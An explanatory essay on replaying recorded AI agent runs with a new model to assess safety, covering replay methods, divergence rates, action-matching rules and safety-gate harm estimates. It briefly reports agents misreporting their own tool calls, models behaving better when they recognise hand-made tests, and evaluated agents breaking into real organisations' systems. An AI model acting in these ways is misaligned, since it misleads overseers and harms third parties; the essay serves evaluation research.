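# When a new model departs from a recorded agent run: what replay can and cannot show about safety

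## What does it mean to replay a recorded agent run with a different model?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools that let it run commands, read files, query a database or send a message. The software around the model gives it a task, executes each tool call the model writes, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches its step limit. Companies keep logs of these runs, and a developer who wants to replace an old model can use them to test the new one. The developer places the new model at some point in the old model's run and observes what it does there.

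The log contains only the responses to the old model's actions, so if the new model acts differently, the log has no response to what it did.

### What a recorded run contains

A recorded run is the stored sequence of an agent's messages, its actions and the responses it received. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls this a transcript; *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists its parts as the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. Some software, such as AISI's evaluation tool Inspect, records more. The Inspect reference page *inspect_ai.event* lists fields for the model's name, the input messages, the tools on offer, the sampling settings, the output, and any errors and retries.

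The model that produced the recorded run is the logged model, and the model now under test is the new model. Write $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $o_t$ for the response to it, and $x$ for what the model has at the outset, namely the task and the descriptions of its tools. The prefix $h_t$ is everything in the conversation when the model chooses its action at step $t$:

$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

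A language model samples its output, so the same prefix can lead to different actions on different tries. We can write this as $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, where $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution over actions $a_t$ given the prefix $h_t$. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses nearly the same notation.

The response $o_t$ depends on the action and on the state of the environment just before it, $e_t$, which includes the files on the disk, the permissions in force and the time of day. The log contains only the parts of $e_t$ that earlier responses happened to reveal. Chawla and Koul (2026) make the same point about individual tools in *Chronicle*, a system for recording and replaying agent runs. A stored output can faithfully stand in for a tool as long as the output depends only on the stored input, which isn't the case for a tool that reads a clock or a database.

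Each action therefore helps determine what the model reads next, which shapes its next action. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) calls this a closed loop and contrasts it with testing single answers. A developer can give a log of ten thousand questions to any model, because the questions do not depend on the answers. In an agent run, however, what the model reads at step 4 depends partly on its action at step 3.

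A recorded run can also contain actions that the agent never took. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports such actions in 68% of 2,334 public records of an airline customer-service test. The test's grader had run the reference solution through the same function that executed the agent's actions. That function added both sets of actions to one list, and the archive stored the list as the agent's own work. In 58 records, the complete reference solution appeared even though the agent had called no tools. The grader's actions usually came at the end of the record, but in some runs that ended with a transfer to a human, they came in the middle, where a replay could include them in a prefix.

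Agents can also misreport their own actions. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent that reported a search in Montreal when its actual call named Ashburn. They propose intercepting calls independently of the agent, and a recording meant for replay should keep the intercepted call rather than the agent's report.

### Why developers replay real runs

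Test designers write some tasks for new models from scratch, but real runs contain details that are hard to invent, such as odd requests, half-finished files, and tools that fail for no visible reason. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with unreleased models, and says that hand-made tests cover only the misbehaviour that somebody thought of. Models also often recognise hand-made tests and may behave better as a result, whereas they seem unable to tell replayed conversations from real use.

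*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for assessing changes to a deployed agent, starts from logs because they are "already in hand", while a new test campaign requires more runs and may still not match deployment.

A recording also holds the situation fixed. Chawla and Koul note that an agent rarely takes the same path when rerun, even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output, and that the world its tools read has changed in the meantime. If a developer runs the new model on last month's task today and gets a different result, either the model or the world may be responsible. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says that variation in a live rerun can come from both the agent and changed tool responses, while a controlled replay fixes the environment, or at least the rule by which tools respond.

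The last reason is safety, because a model run against a stored file can propose any action without causing a customer to lose data. Zhao and colleagues say that a live trial exposes users to the risk under assessment, and OpenAI calls resampling agent runs with real tool access "potentially dangerous". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models under test broke into the real systems of three organisations. India's computer emergency response team has also warned that agents under evaluation reached live systems of several Indian organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission*.

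### A storage agent and a wildcard

Suppose a company has an agent that manages the backups of its orders database. Each backup is a snapshot, a copy of the data as it stood on one day. The agent's task is to free space by deleting expired snapshots, and the recorded run has five steps.

| Step | Recorded action | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the backups | Seven snapshots, `orders-01` to `orders-07`, with their dates |
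| 2 | Read the retention policy | Keep every snapshot for 30 days |
| 3 | Delete `orders-01`, `orders-02` and `orders-03` | 3 snapshots deleted |
| 4 | List the backups again | Four snapshots, `orders-04` to `orders-07` |
| 5 | Write a report | Report saved |

By the dates in the list, the first three snapshots are older than 30 days and the other four are not, so the logged model completed its task correctly.

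Now the developer gives the new model the prefix $h_3$, which consists of the task, the list and the policy. The new model writes `delete orders-*`. The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any ending, so the pattern covers all seven snapshots. Step 3 is the first deviation, the first step at which the new model's action differs from the recorded one. (Gonuguntla's measurements suggest that deviations this early are common.)

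The log holds no response to this command. The list of snapshots shows which names the pattern matches, but not what the storage system would have done. It might have deleted all seven snapshots, four of which the company still needs. If it locks anything younger than 30 days, it would have deleted only the three expired snapshots, and the reckless command would have left the disk in the same state as the careful one. Or it might have asked for confirmation, and the new model might have reconsidered. The recorded run is compatible with all of these outcomes because the logged model never did anything that would have revealed the difference.

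### Three kinds of replay

Truncated replay ends at the wildcard. The evaluator gives the new model the prefix and scores its next action or turn without executing anything. OpenAI's method, in its basic form, does this with chat conversations, regenerating one response in each. An evaluator can repeat this at steps 4 and 5, using the recorded prefix each time, but the new model is never shown the results of its own actions. In the storage example, the evaluator learns only that the model, given this history, proposed deleting seven snapshots when the policy allowed three.

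Partial replay continues past step 3 without a real storage system. It serves recorded responses where they fit and otherwise returns a cached response, a simulated one or an error message. Systems differ in how they decide whether a recorded response fits. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up a stored tool response by the tool's name and a hash of the arguments, a short fingerprint computed from their exact content. `orders-*` has a different fingerprint from the three names, so the lookup finds nothing. Chronicle, which Chawla and Koul built to test changes to an agent's code, looks up stored responses by the tool's name and the order of the calls. Under that rule, the wildcard deletion would receive "3 snapshots deleted", because it would be the run's first delete call, as the recorded deletion was.

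*Replayable Financial Agents* concludes that a fixed list of responses is not enough once the agent asks different questions, and that calls with no recorded match need an explicit rule. For the wildcard, the rule might return an error, search other runs for a similar command, or have another language model write a plausible reply. The new model then continues from whatever it receives, so steps 4 and 5 of its run depend on that choice.

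Branch-point replay restores the environment to its state at a chosen step and lets the new model act in it from there. The evaluator needs a separate copy of the storage system with all seven snapshots, the same policy and the same permissions. To get it, the evaluator can load a state saved during the original run, or start from a fresh copy and repeat the recorded actions up to step 2. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for finding the step that caused an agent's failure, repeats the recorded actions in a deterministic environment and checks that every observation is byte-for-byte identical to the original before it changes anything. Gonuguntla re-executes the recorded commands in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, and then gives the new model the recorded conversation.

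The copied system now processes the wildcard and returns a real response. The new model can list the remaining snapshots, notice that four too many are gone and raise the alarm, or it can report three deletions as if nothing had gone wrong. The copy has to be isolated from the original. Chawla and Koul, whose six test incidents include the deletion of a production file, advise running any live destructive tool against a sandbox.

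A single branch can mislead because the logged model might also have written something different on a second try. Gonuguntla therefore pairs each branch with a control branch, in which the logged model continues from the same step. The control branch shows how much difference chance alone produces.

### Two counterfactual questions

What would have happened had the new model acted here? Spelled out, the question runs as follows. Take the recorded run up to step $t$, with the environment in the state it had at that moment. Let the new model choose the action at step $t$ and every action after it, and change nothing else. Which outcomes follow, and how often? With $Y$ for the outcome (say, whether the company loses a snapshot it should have kept) and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ for the new model, this is

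$$P(Y \mid h_t, e_t, \mathrm{do}(\pi_{\text{new}} \text{ from step } t))$$

The "do" comes from causal inference, where it marks a change that someone makes from outside, as opposed to a pattern in data already collected. Shah's `do_policy` operation has this form and swaps the model from a given step onward. We call the question of what happens after such a swap the branch question.

"Every action after it" means that the new model also takes all the later actions. In *ReplayRCA*, by contrast, the evaluator replaces a single action and the original model then continues. That design can show whether the wildcard was the step that caused the failure, but not whether the new model would have cleaned up after itself. "Nothing else" assumes, as Zhao and colleagues spell out, that the tools, users and serving software stay the same and that none of them reacts to news of the change.

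The question is "how often" because the answer is a distribution. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) examines a stricter counterfactual, which is what would have happened on that particular occasion if the agent had received a different prompt. It keeps the original run's randomness fixed by reusing the random numbers behind the model's choice of words and inferring the chance events in the environment. Most replays draw new randomness for each continuation. That seems the right choice when the model changes, because it is not clear what it would mean for two different models to have the same randomness, and because a developer mostly wants to know how often the wildcard occurs.

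The deployment question is a different one: what would happen if the new model were deployed from the start?

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\pi_{\text{new}} \text{ from step } 1))$$

Here the probability is over the tasks and starting states that the new model would meet in use. There is no recorded prefix, so every step comes from the new model. Even accurate answers to the branch question cover situations in proportion to how often the *logged* model got into them.

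The gap between replay and deployment can be large. In another invented example, a new model deletes by wildcard if and only if it has not read the retention policy, which it skips in 10% of its own runs. The logged model always read the policy, so every branch from step 3 starts with the policy already in the conversation. Replay therefore shows no wildcard deletions, although they would occur in 10% of deployed runs. Replay can also overstate failures. If the logged model made mistakes that the new model would have avoided, the branches start from those mistakes and can contain many failures that users would never see.

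The two questions are most similar at $t = 1$, where the prefix contains only the task and the new model inherits no earlier choices. Even then, the tasks are ones people gave the old model. OpenAI lists this as a limit of its method, since users may treat a more capable model differently. For example, a company that has come to trust its storage agent may well give it more than one database.

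## How soon does a new model leave the recorded path?

In the experiments that have measured it, a new model usually leaves the recorded path at its first action or within a few steps. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the change of model, because a model often departs from its own recorded runs too, and the measurement depends on which differences the evaluator counts as departures.

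### Swapping models partway through a coding task

Gonuguntla measured this directly by replacing one model with another partway through coding tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues in which automated tests check the agent's fix. The agent acted by running shell commands and had at most 50 steps. The two models were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, both run at temperature 0.

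For each task, one of two models first worked until its run ended. Gonuguntla then returned to two points in that run, 30% and 70% of the way through, and started two branches from each. The other model took over in the swap branch, while the original model continued in the control branch. Checks on the rebuilt containers make it unlikely that faulty restoration caused what happened in the branches. The larger model took over in three rounds of 30 tasks each, and the smaller model in another three. This gave 717 scored pairs, each consisting of a branch and the rest of the original run.

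When the takeover came at 30%, the larger model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% of branches, and the smaller model's in 77%. In the matching control branches, the first action differed in 35% and 6%, respectively.

Gonuguntla also calculated how much of the remaining recording was still valid, meaning the share of the recorded actions that the branch repeated before its first deviation. After that, the recording describes a state that the branch is not in.

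| Model that takes over | Takeover point | Still valid, swap branch | Still valid, control branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 30% | 3% | 27% |
| Larger | 70% | 34% | 63% |
| Smaller | 30% | 8% | 74% |
| Smaller | 70% | 39% | 86% |

Late swaps look much better partly because agreement is measured as a share of the steps that remain. In a 50-step run, four steps of agreement are 11% of the remaining steps after a takeover 30% of the way through, and 27% after one at 70%. The new models also agreed for longer when they took over late. Among the branches that diverged, the larger model matched an average of 0.6 actions after an early takeover and 3.6 after a late one, and the smaller model matched 2.1 and 4.1. Gonuguntla's explanation is that a model taking over late inherits work the first model has already completed.

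These figures come from a narrow setting, with one model family and one piece of agent software. Both models were quantised, meaning that their weights were stored in a low-precision number format to save memory. The two used different formats, so a swap changed both the model and the format. The models working alone solved only 0–3% of the tasks. Gonuguntla argues that this does not matter for divergence, because a replayed state is wrong whether or not the agent would have succeeded. That seems right as an argument that recordings go stale, but the rate of divergence could easily differ for competent models, because an agent that knows how to fix a bug may have fewer plausible next steps than one that doesn't.

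### A model also departs from its own runs

At temperature 0 a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so a control branch should in principle repeat the recorded run exactly. In Gonuguntla's experiment, which used the same temperature for both models, the smaller model's control branches departed from the recording at some point in over 90% of cases, and the larger model's in about half.

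The usual explanation is that the server processes requests in batches, which can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and found that temperature 0 delayed divergence but did not prevent it. The median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56 for one model and from 9 to 32 for another. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later put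 its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

A developer has to subtract this variation, the noise floor, before attributing a deviation to a new model. Without control branches, Gonuguntla's two kinds of early swap would look almost the same, at 74% when the larger model takes over and 77% when the smaller one does. With them, the excess over chance is 39 percentage points for the larger model and 71 for the smaller. Nearly half of the 74% is variation that the logged model shows on its own.

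The control branch measures only how much the *logged* model varies. The new model's own randomness affects the swap branch but not the control. When the erratic smaller model replaced the steadier larger one, some of the 71 points may have come from the smaller model's inconsistency rather than from a consistent tendency to choose different actions. Running the new model several times from the same point would help separate the two.

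Control branches can also expose faults in the recording. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes training a model for office work, warns that a chat log is not an exact record of what a model read. Converting the text back into tokens can produce different tokens, and the template that formats the conversation can render earlier messages differently. If the logged model no longer behaves as recorded after such a conversion, its control branch will show the change.

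The airline records that contain the grader's actions pose a similar problem. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded score in 70% of the records it compared, and in 92% after the grader's actions were removed. An evaluator who used the uncorrected records would count a deviation whenever the new model failed to repeat one of the grader's actions. The logged model would be counted as deviating at the same place, because no agent had taken that action.

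### None of 99 runs

Zhao and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether a new model would reproduce an entire recorded run. The recorded agent used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and worked in a shell sandbox for up to 15 steps. The new model was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. At each recorded decision, the model under test received the recorded input and the recorded seed, the number that fixes the random draws when a model samples its output. A run counted as reproduced only if the model never departed from it. The evaluator does not need to restore the environment, because each recorded input puts the model back on the recorded path.

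The new model reproduced none of the 99 runs, while the logged model reproduced all of them. Based on the new model's result, Zhao and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that it would reproduce at most 3.7% of such runs.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the logged model with different kernels, the low-level programs that carry out its arithmetic, and it reproduced only 2 of the 99 runs. With a different numerical precision, it reproduced 1. The new model reproduced 0, but chance can easily produce a gap between 0 and 2 in 99 runs, so this measure can't distinguish a new model from the old model on a differently configured server. The contrast between 0 and 99 is therefore a poor measure of how differently the new model behaves. The test shows that the log alone can't determine what would happen in these runs under the new model, but it provides little evidence of whether the new model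 is more careful or more reckless.

The logged model got its perfect score with the seeds and serving configuration held fixed, even though the agent had sampled its actions at temperature 0.7, which is supposed to produce variety. Gonuguntla's models often failed to repeat themselves even at temperature 0. Repetition therefore seems to depend at least as much on the server as on the temperature. Restarting the server can also change the output. In Zhao and colleagues' test, all 40 probe inputs gave the same output when repeated within one server process, but 14 gave different outputs in different processes. If a developer changes the model and the serving software in the same release, replay cannot show which change caused a deviation.

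### Which differences count?

Gonuguntla compares exact command strings, so `ls -l` and `ls -la` would count as different actions, although both list the files in a directory. A control branch does not fully correct for this, because each model may have its own consistent way of writing the same command. The swap branch would then deviate where the control does not, even though the agents are doing the same thing. The 74% and 77% are therefore best read as upper estimates of how often the new model did something materially different.

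Comparing everything the model writes would be stricter still. Docker's *replay* package (2026) compares only tool calls and their arguments, because two runs almost always word things differently even when they do the same work. Recorded network traffic also varies in ways that don't matter, and *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) separates meaningful differences in web request headers from irrelevant ones.

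The storage agent's step 3 illustrates what each test does. The recorded action there deletes three expired snapshots, `orders-01`, `orders-02` and `orders-03`. Suppose that none of them is locked and that the delete tool has two optional settings. `verbose` makes it print more detail, and `ignore_locks` makes it delete even snapshots that the system has locked against deletion. Here are three actions the new model might propose.

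| Proposed action | Exact text | Same tool | Same tool and recorded arguments, extras allowed | Same snapshots left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the same three, with `verbose` | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Delete the same three, with `ignore_locks` | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Delete `orders-*` | Different | Same | Different | Depends on the locks |

Exact matching flags all three, including the harmless first one. Over thousands of runs, such false alarms make the new model appear to have left the recorded path when the only difference is a longer printout.

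Matching on the tool's name alone has the opposite fault, because it accepts the wildcard deletion. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for predicting an agent's success from the consistency of its repeated runs. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, 41–60% of the steps were `go to`, so ignoring arguments hid important differences in destination. In AppWorld, where agents choose among many functions, the function's name already carried most of the information, and name-only matching did slightly better. The storage agent's `delete` is more like `go to`, since nearly all of the danger is in the argument.

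The fourth column follows a rule from *RC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools. The new call must use the same tool and include every reference argument with the same value, but it may add optional arguments. This rule makes sense for rewarding an agent for completing its task. In a safety test, however, the call counts as a match whether it adds `verbose` or `ignore_locks`, because the rule doesn't take into account what the extra argument does.

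Comparing effects solves only some of these problems. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) gives the example of a series of calls ending in `fillTank(amount=10)`, which strict matching penalises even though it produces the same state as `fillTank(amount=20)`. Its benchmark also compares a hash of the final state with the expected one. But that comparison would miss the `ignore_locks` deletion, which leaves the same four snapshots because no lock applied that time. On another day the same behaviour could destroy a protected backup. The final state is also the same if locks stop the wildcard from deleting anything recent, although the developer would certainly want to know that the model had tried it. State comparisons also miss read-only actions, such as printing a password. For the wildcard, the evaluator would also need a working copy of the storage system to produce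 a final state.

Some researchers use a language model as the judge. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) uses one to check whether two calls use the same tool, have values with the same meaning (such as "NYC" and "New York") and would give the user the same result. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, score equivalent actions 0, contradictory ones 1 and unclear cases 0.5. Such a judge can match calls that are spelled differently, but it can only infer how the tool behaves. For example, the text of the wildcard command doesn't show whether the storage system locks recent snapshots.

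Written rules can also be loose. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents, has to match file searches that different agents run with different programs, such as `grep` and `rg`. Its rules also treat two actions as equivalent when they read or edit regions of a file that overlap by at least 30%. Two edits to the same lines could therefore count as equivalent even if one fixes a security check and the other removes it.

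Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their replay tool, Chronicle, checks only how many times each named call occurs, not the order of the calls. If a new storage agent deletes before reading the retention policy instead of after, Chronicle won't detect the change, because the call counts are the same. Chawla and Koul suggest adding a check on the sequence.

But requiring the same sequence of actions can overstate the difference between two runs, since they may rejoin after their first deviation. Ma and colleagues show ten successful ALFWorld runs of one model on one task. Five began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. All ten later arrived at the same second countertop and took identical actions from there. Comparing runs from the two groups by step number would pair actions from different situations, because the extra `look` shifts every later action by one step.

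No single test for whether two actions match seems right for every action. An evaluator could reasonably ignore the formatting of a file listing but require every argument to match when the agent deletes data, sends a message or changes permissions. A divergence rate means little without the test that produced it. Reporting the rate under both a strict and a loose test would show how much it depends on the test.

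### Why long runs rarely survive intact

Even a model that nearly always agrees with the recording will leave a long run eventually. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the new model's action at step $t$ matches the recorded one, given the recorded prefix $h_t$. If the model samples afresh at each step, the probability that it matches a whole run of $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{no deviation in } n \text{ steps}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

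With 98% agreement at every step, 36% of 50-step runs follow the recorded path to the end. With 90% agreement, only 0.5% do, and half of the runs have left the path by about the seventh step. The five-step storage run would follow the path to the end in 59% of replays at 90% agreement.

The same calculation makes the 0-of-99 result less surprising. If a new model took the recorded action three times out of four, it would complete a 15-step run without deviating about once in 75 attempts, so finding no such runs in 99 would not be unusual. A whole-run score can therefore be zero even when the models agree on most individual actions.

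An average agreement rate can mislead, however, because agreement varies between runs and within them. Suppose the new model always agrees in half of the runs and agrees at 96% of steps in the other half. The average is again 98%, but 56% of 50-step runs now stay on the recorded path to the end, instead of 36%. Variation within a run has the opposite effect. If a run has one step where the models agree half the time and 49 where they agree 99% of the time, the average is still 98%, but the chance of staying on the path to the end is 31%.

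Gonuguntla's results suggest that the constant-rate calculation can be very inaccurate. When the smaller model took over early, it matched the first recorded action in 23% of branches. If that rate had applied at every later step, the branches would have matched only 0.3 actions on average before deviating. The observed average was 2.1, so a branch that matched the first action tended to match several more.

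Zhao and colleagues saw a slower decline when they kept the model and changed the agent's safety gate, software that refuses risky tool calls and lets the agent try again. The share of runs in which the new gate would have acted exactly like the old one fell from 77% after one step to 57% after 40. If 23% of the remaining runs had deviated at every step, almost none would have been left. However, a gate changes a run only when it refuses a call, while a new model chooses an action at every step. The share of intact runs can never rise as runs get longer, but finding out how fast it falls requires measuring it.

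Developers with access to the new model's token probabilities can estimate agreement without sampling actions, by calculating the probability the model assigns to each recorded action. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 models on 500 recorded ALFWorld runs. In a separate check with eight models, distances based on these probabilities ranked pairs of models in nearly the same order as differences measured from the models' own runs (a rank correlation of 0.95), but overstated the size of the differences by a median factor of 7.5. The method may therefore help a developer choose which of several candidate models is likely to stay closest to the old one, but it is a poor guide to how far apart two models are. Like exact matching, it is also strict about wording, since a model that would write the same command with its options in a different order may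 give the recorded version a low probability.

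## What goes wrong if the recorded responses are served anyway?

Once the new model departs from the recorded run, the remaining responses in the log show the results of the logged model's actions, not the new model's. An evaluator can still serve them, which takes almost no resources and lets the run reach an end that a grader can score.

### The storage run after the wildcard

Suppose the storage system in the example has no locks, so `delete orders-*` would delete all seven snapshots. The new model issues that command at step 3, and the evaluator returns the recorded response from the log.

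| Step | New model's action | Recorded response | What the storage system would have returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Delete `orders-*` | 3 snapshots deleted | 7 snapshots deleted |
| 4 | List the backups | Four snapshots, `orders-04` to `orders-07` | No snapshots |
| 5 | Write a report | Report saved | Report saved |

The response at step 3 belongs to a different command, in which the logged model named three snapshots. The new model cannot tell this, and "3 snapshots deleted" is a believable result for its own command, since a system that protects recent backups would return the same message. The new model therefore receives false evidence that its command was safe.

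At step 4, the list still contains four snapshots that the command would have deleted. The list is consistent with the previous response because both come from the same recording, so nothing looks wrong. The new model reports that it removed the expired snapshots and kept the rest. A grader that compares the last list with the retention policy passes the run, although on the real system the company would have lost every snapshot.

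In other cases the new model can see a contradiction. Suppose a more cautious model deletes only `orders-01` and then lists the backups to check the result. A replay that matches calls by name and order returns "3 snapshots deleted", followed by a list that is also missing `orders-02` and `orders-03`. The model might report a fault, try to restore the two snapshots or ask a human for help. These are sensible reactions to what it has read, but they reveal little about how it would behave with a working storage system. A grader could easily mark the run as a failure. The model might also infer that it is in a test, and the replay would then lose the realism that made real runs attractive.

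Counting calls, as Chawla and Koul's Chronicle does, would not solve the problem. In this example, the cautious model would trigger an error because it deletes the second snapshot with a separate command. The reckless model's wildcard delete would pass because it is a single call, like the recorded one.

Recorded web pages can stop matching the agent's actions just as quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the two runs' pages had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means that both pages contain the same words. The agent chose the same next action in only 28% of paired runs. Since pages on one website usually share menus and footers, the main content of the two pages may have had little in common. An evaluator who served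 the original pages would be showing the agent pages it had not opened.

### Harm credited to the wrong model

Replay hides the harm in the wildcard example, but it can also show harm that the new model didn't cause. Suppose the logged model was the reckless one, and its run contains the wildcard, followed by "7 snapshots deleted" and an empty list. A careful new model deletes the three expired snapshots by name, receives those same responses, and appears to have destroyed the company's backups.

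Serving the recorded responses can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. In both examples, it moves the new model's result closer to the logged model's, which hides the difference the evaluator wants to find.

Chawla and Koul show a similar effect with changes to an agent's tools. Each of their six incidents includes the original tool, which does something unsafe, and a corrected version that blocks the action. In one incident, the original tool sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request for about $1,000. A test that served every recorded response failed both the original and the corrected tools in all six incidents, because it never ran the tools' code.

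Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools. The test that served every recorded response detected none. A test that ran the tools on the recorded inputs detected 51, including every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, corrections and checks together, so the counts are weak evidence of how many faults such tests would catch in practice. The first test's failure is more general, because a stored result cannot depend on code that never runs or on a new model's command that is never executed.

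Replaying the logged model's later *actions* can also hide a change. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had models regenerate one privileged action (one that needs the user's permission) and then replayed the original later steps. In 23 of 78 cases, the run passed a check of the final outcome even though the action or its effect had changed. The changes were not necessarily harmful, but an evaluator who looked only at the final outcome would have missed them.

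### Predictions stitched together from logs

Gonuguntla tested a related shortcut that uses the new model's own logs. To predict how well a second model would finish a coding task that the first one started, an evaluator could skip the run and look up how the second model did when it attempted the whole task alone. Gonuguntla doesn't claim that any published benchmark uses this exact rule, but argues that any log-based prediction of a mid-run switch must make a similar assumption, that a model's logged performance carries over when it continues another model's work.

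The coding experiment included both solo runs and swap branches, so the predictions could be checked against the branches. In 97–100% of cases, depending on the direction and timing of the switch, the predictions matched the branches on whether the agent solved the task.

This agreement is almost meaningless, because only three of the 356 branches solved their task. An evaluator who ignored the logs and always predicted failure would have been right 353 times (99.2%). The log-based predictions were right 351 times (98.6%).

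The five errors were predictions of failure for the three branches that succeeded and predictions of success for two branches that failed, so predictions from the logs were never right about a success. Always predicting failure would have got two of these five cases right.

Five cases are too few to show how often such predictions fail, and these five are not independent. Two of the three successes came from the same task, which the larger model solved from both takeover points. The two false predictions of success may also share a task, because the method makes the same prediction for a task at either takeover point. A method with a 50% chance of recognising each of the two tasks that a switch solved would still miss both a quarter of the time. Gonuguntla claims only the direction of the result, which seems about as much as the data can support.

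The patches (code changes) that the agents submitted also matched poorly. The text similarity between predicted and actual patches, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged between 0.00 and 0.11. When Gonuguntla used a model's recorded run to predict that same model's control branch, the average was 0.31 for the smaller model and 0.53 for the larger. Chance alone therefore makes patches hard to predict, and changing the model makes them much harder to predict. These averages exclude pairs in which neither run produced a patch, which would otherwise count as perfect matches. Pairs in which only one run produced a patch are included and score 0, so some of the dissimilarity may come from runs that submitted nothing. Two patches can also fix the same bug with different text.

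### What an agent does after a refusal

Zhao and colleagues tested changes to the agent's safety gate with many more runs. In the recorded runs, the gate let every command through. The proposed retry gates would refuse any command that a monitoring model scored as too risky, and no recorded run shows what the agent does after a refusal.

The log contained 7,200 runs. The more lenient gate would have refused a command in 14% of them, and the stricter gate in 41%. Zhao and colleagues estimated from the log how often the agent would cause harm under each gate, then compared the estimates with live runs. Harm meant executing a command that broke the sandbox's rules, for example by using the network or changing files outside the permitted folders.

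| How the evaluator treats a refusal | Harm, lenient gate | Harm, strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| The log continues unchanged | 0.3445 | 0.3445 |
| The refused command disappears and the rest of the log stays | 0.3108 | 0.1904 |
| The run ends | 0.2445 | 0.1002 |
| Live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |

If the log continues unchanged, the gate has no effect, so the estimate is the same for every gate. It was too high by 0.057 for the lenient gate and by 0.179 for the strict one. The strict gate intervened in about three times as many runs, and its error was about three times as large. This is roughly as expected, because a gate only changes runs in which it refuses a command. A new model may deviate in nearly every run, so the error could be much larger.

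Ending the run at the first refusal underestimates the harm, by 0.043 and 0.065. It leaves out any harm an agent does after a refusal, and in the live runs some agents evidently did more. Removing only the refused commands, an analysis that Zhao and colleagues added later, came closest but still overstated the harm. It keeps the agent's later commands as though the agent had never read the refusal.

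These errors can change a decision. Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to approve a gate only if harm was at most 0.25 and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. On the live runs, the strict gate passed and the lenient gate failed. The estimates made by ending the run at a refusal, taken at face value, would reverse both decisions. The lenient gate would pass with harm just below the limit, and the strict gate would fail with task success of 33.4%.

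The actual rule also required a margin for statistical uncertainty. With that margin, the shortcut would still have rejected the good gate, but it would have rejected the bad one too. Continuing the interrupted runs from saved copies of the environment gave the right decision for both gates.

### What fixed evidence can still test

Recorded responses can still provide a fair test when the model's actions do not affect them. Vispute and Kadam propose such a test, called "mock replay". The new model receives the exact tool outputs from a recorded investigation. The evaluator then compares the new model's observations from each output, its inferences and its final conclusion with those of the logged model.

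Their example is an agent that investigates why users cannot connect to a database. Its first check shows that the database's network address works, and its second shows that the listener, the program that accepts connections, is down on one of three servers. The logged model then examines that server and concludes that it ran out of memory. None of these checks changes the servers, so a new model can read the same outputs without contradicting them. The evaluator can test whether the new model notices the missing listener or wrongly blames the network, and how confident it is in its diagnosis.

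Mock replay does not test how the new model would look for evidence. The logged model examined the third server because it had already found a fault there. A new model that would have kept investigating the network still receives the third server's logs, and may reach the right diagnosis because of them. Two models could therefore agree more often under mock replay than they would if each investigated alone.

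Comparing inferences is also weak because it relies on the model's own account of its reasoning. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that this account may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and that the style of explanation varies between model families. Two written inferences may therefore differ only in style. They plan to try mock replay on 50 incidents, changing the prompt instead of the model, but report no results yet.

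In the storage example, mock replay would suit the first two steps. An evaluator could give the new model the list of backups and the retention policy, and ask which snapshots have expired. A correct answer would show that the model can apply the policy to the dates. But the same model could still write the wildcard at step 3 because it is shorter.

### Calls that reach live systems

Replay software can also make the opposite mistake and call a live system when it should return a stored response. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for recording and replaying agent runs, and reports this problem in the system's default mode, "mocked", which returns stored model responses. In a test on ten recorded scenarios, the replays showed no sign of calling a live model, but only two finished within five minutes. The other eight were stuck on network connections and similar steps.

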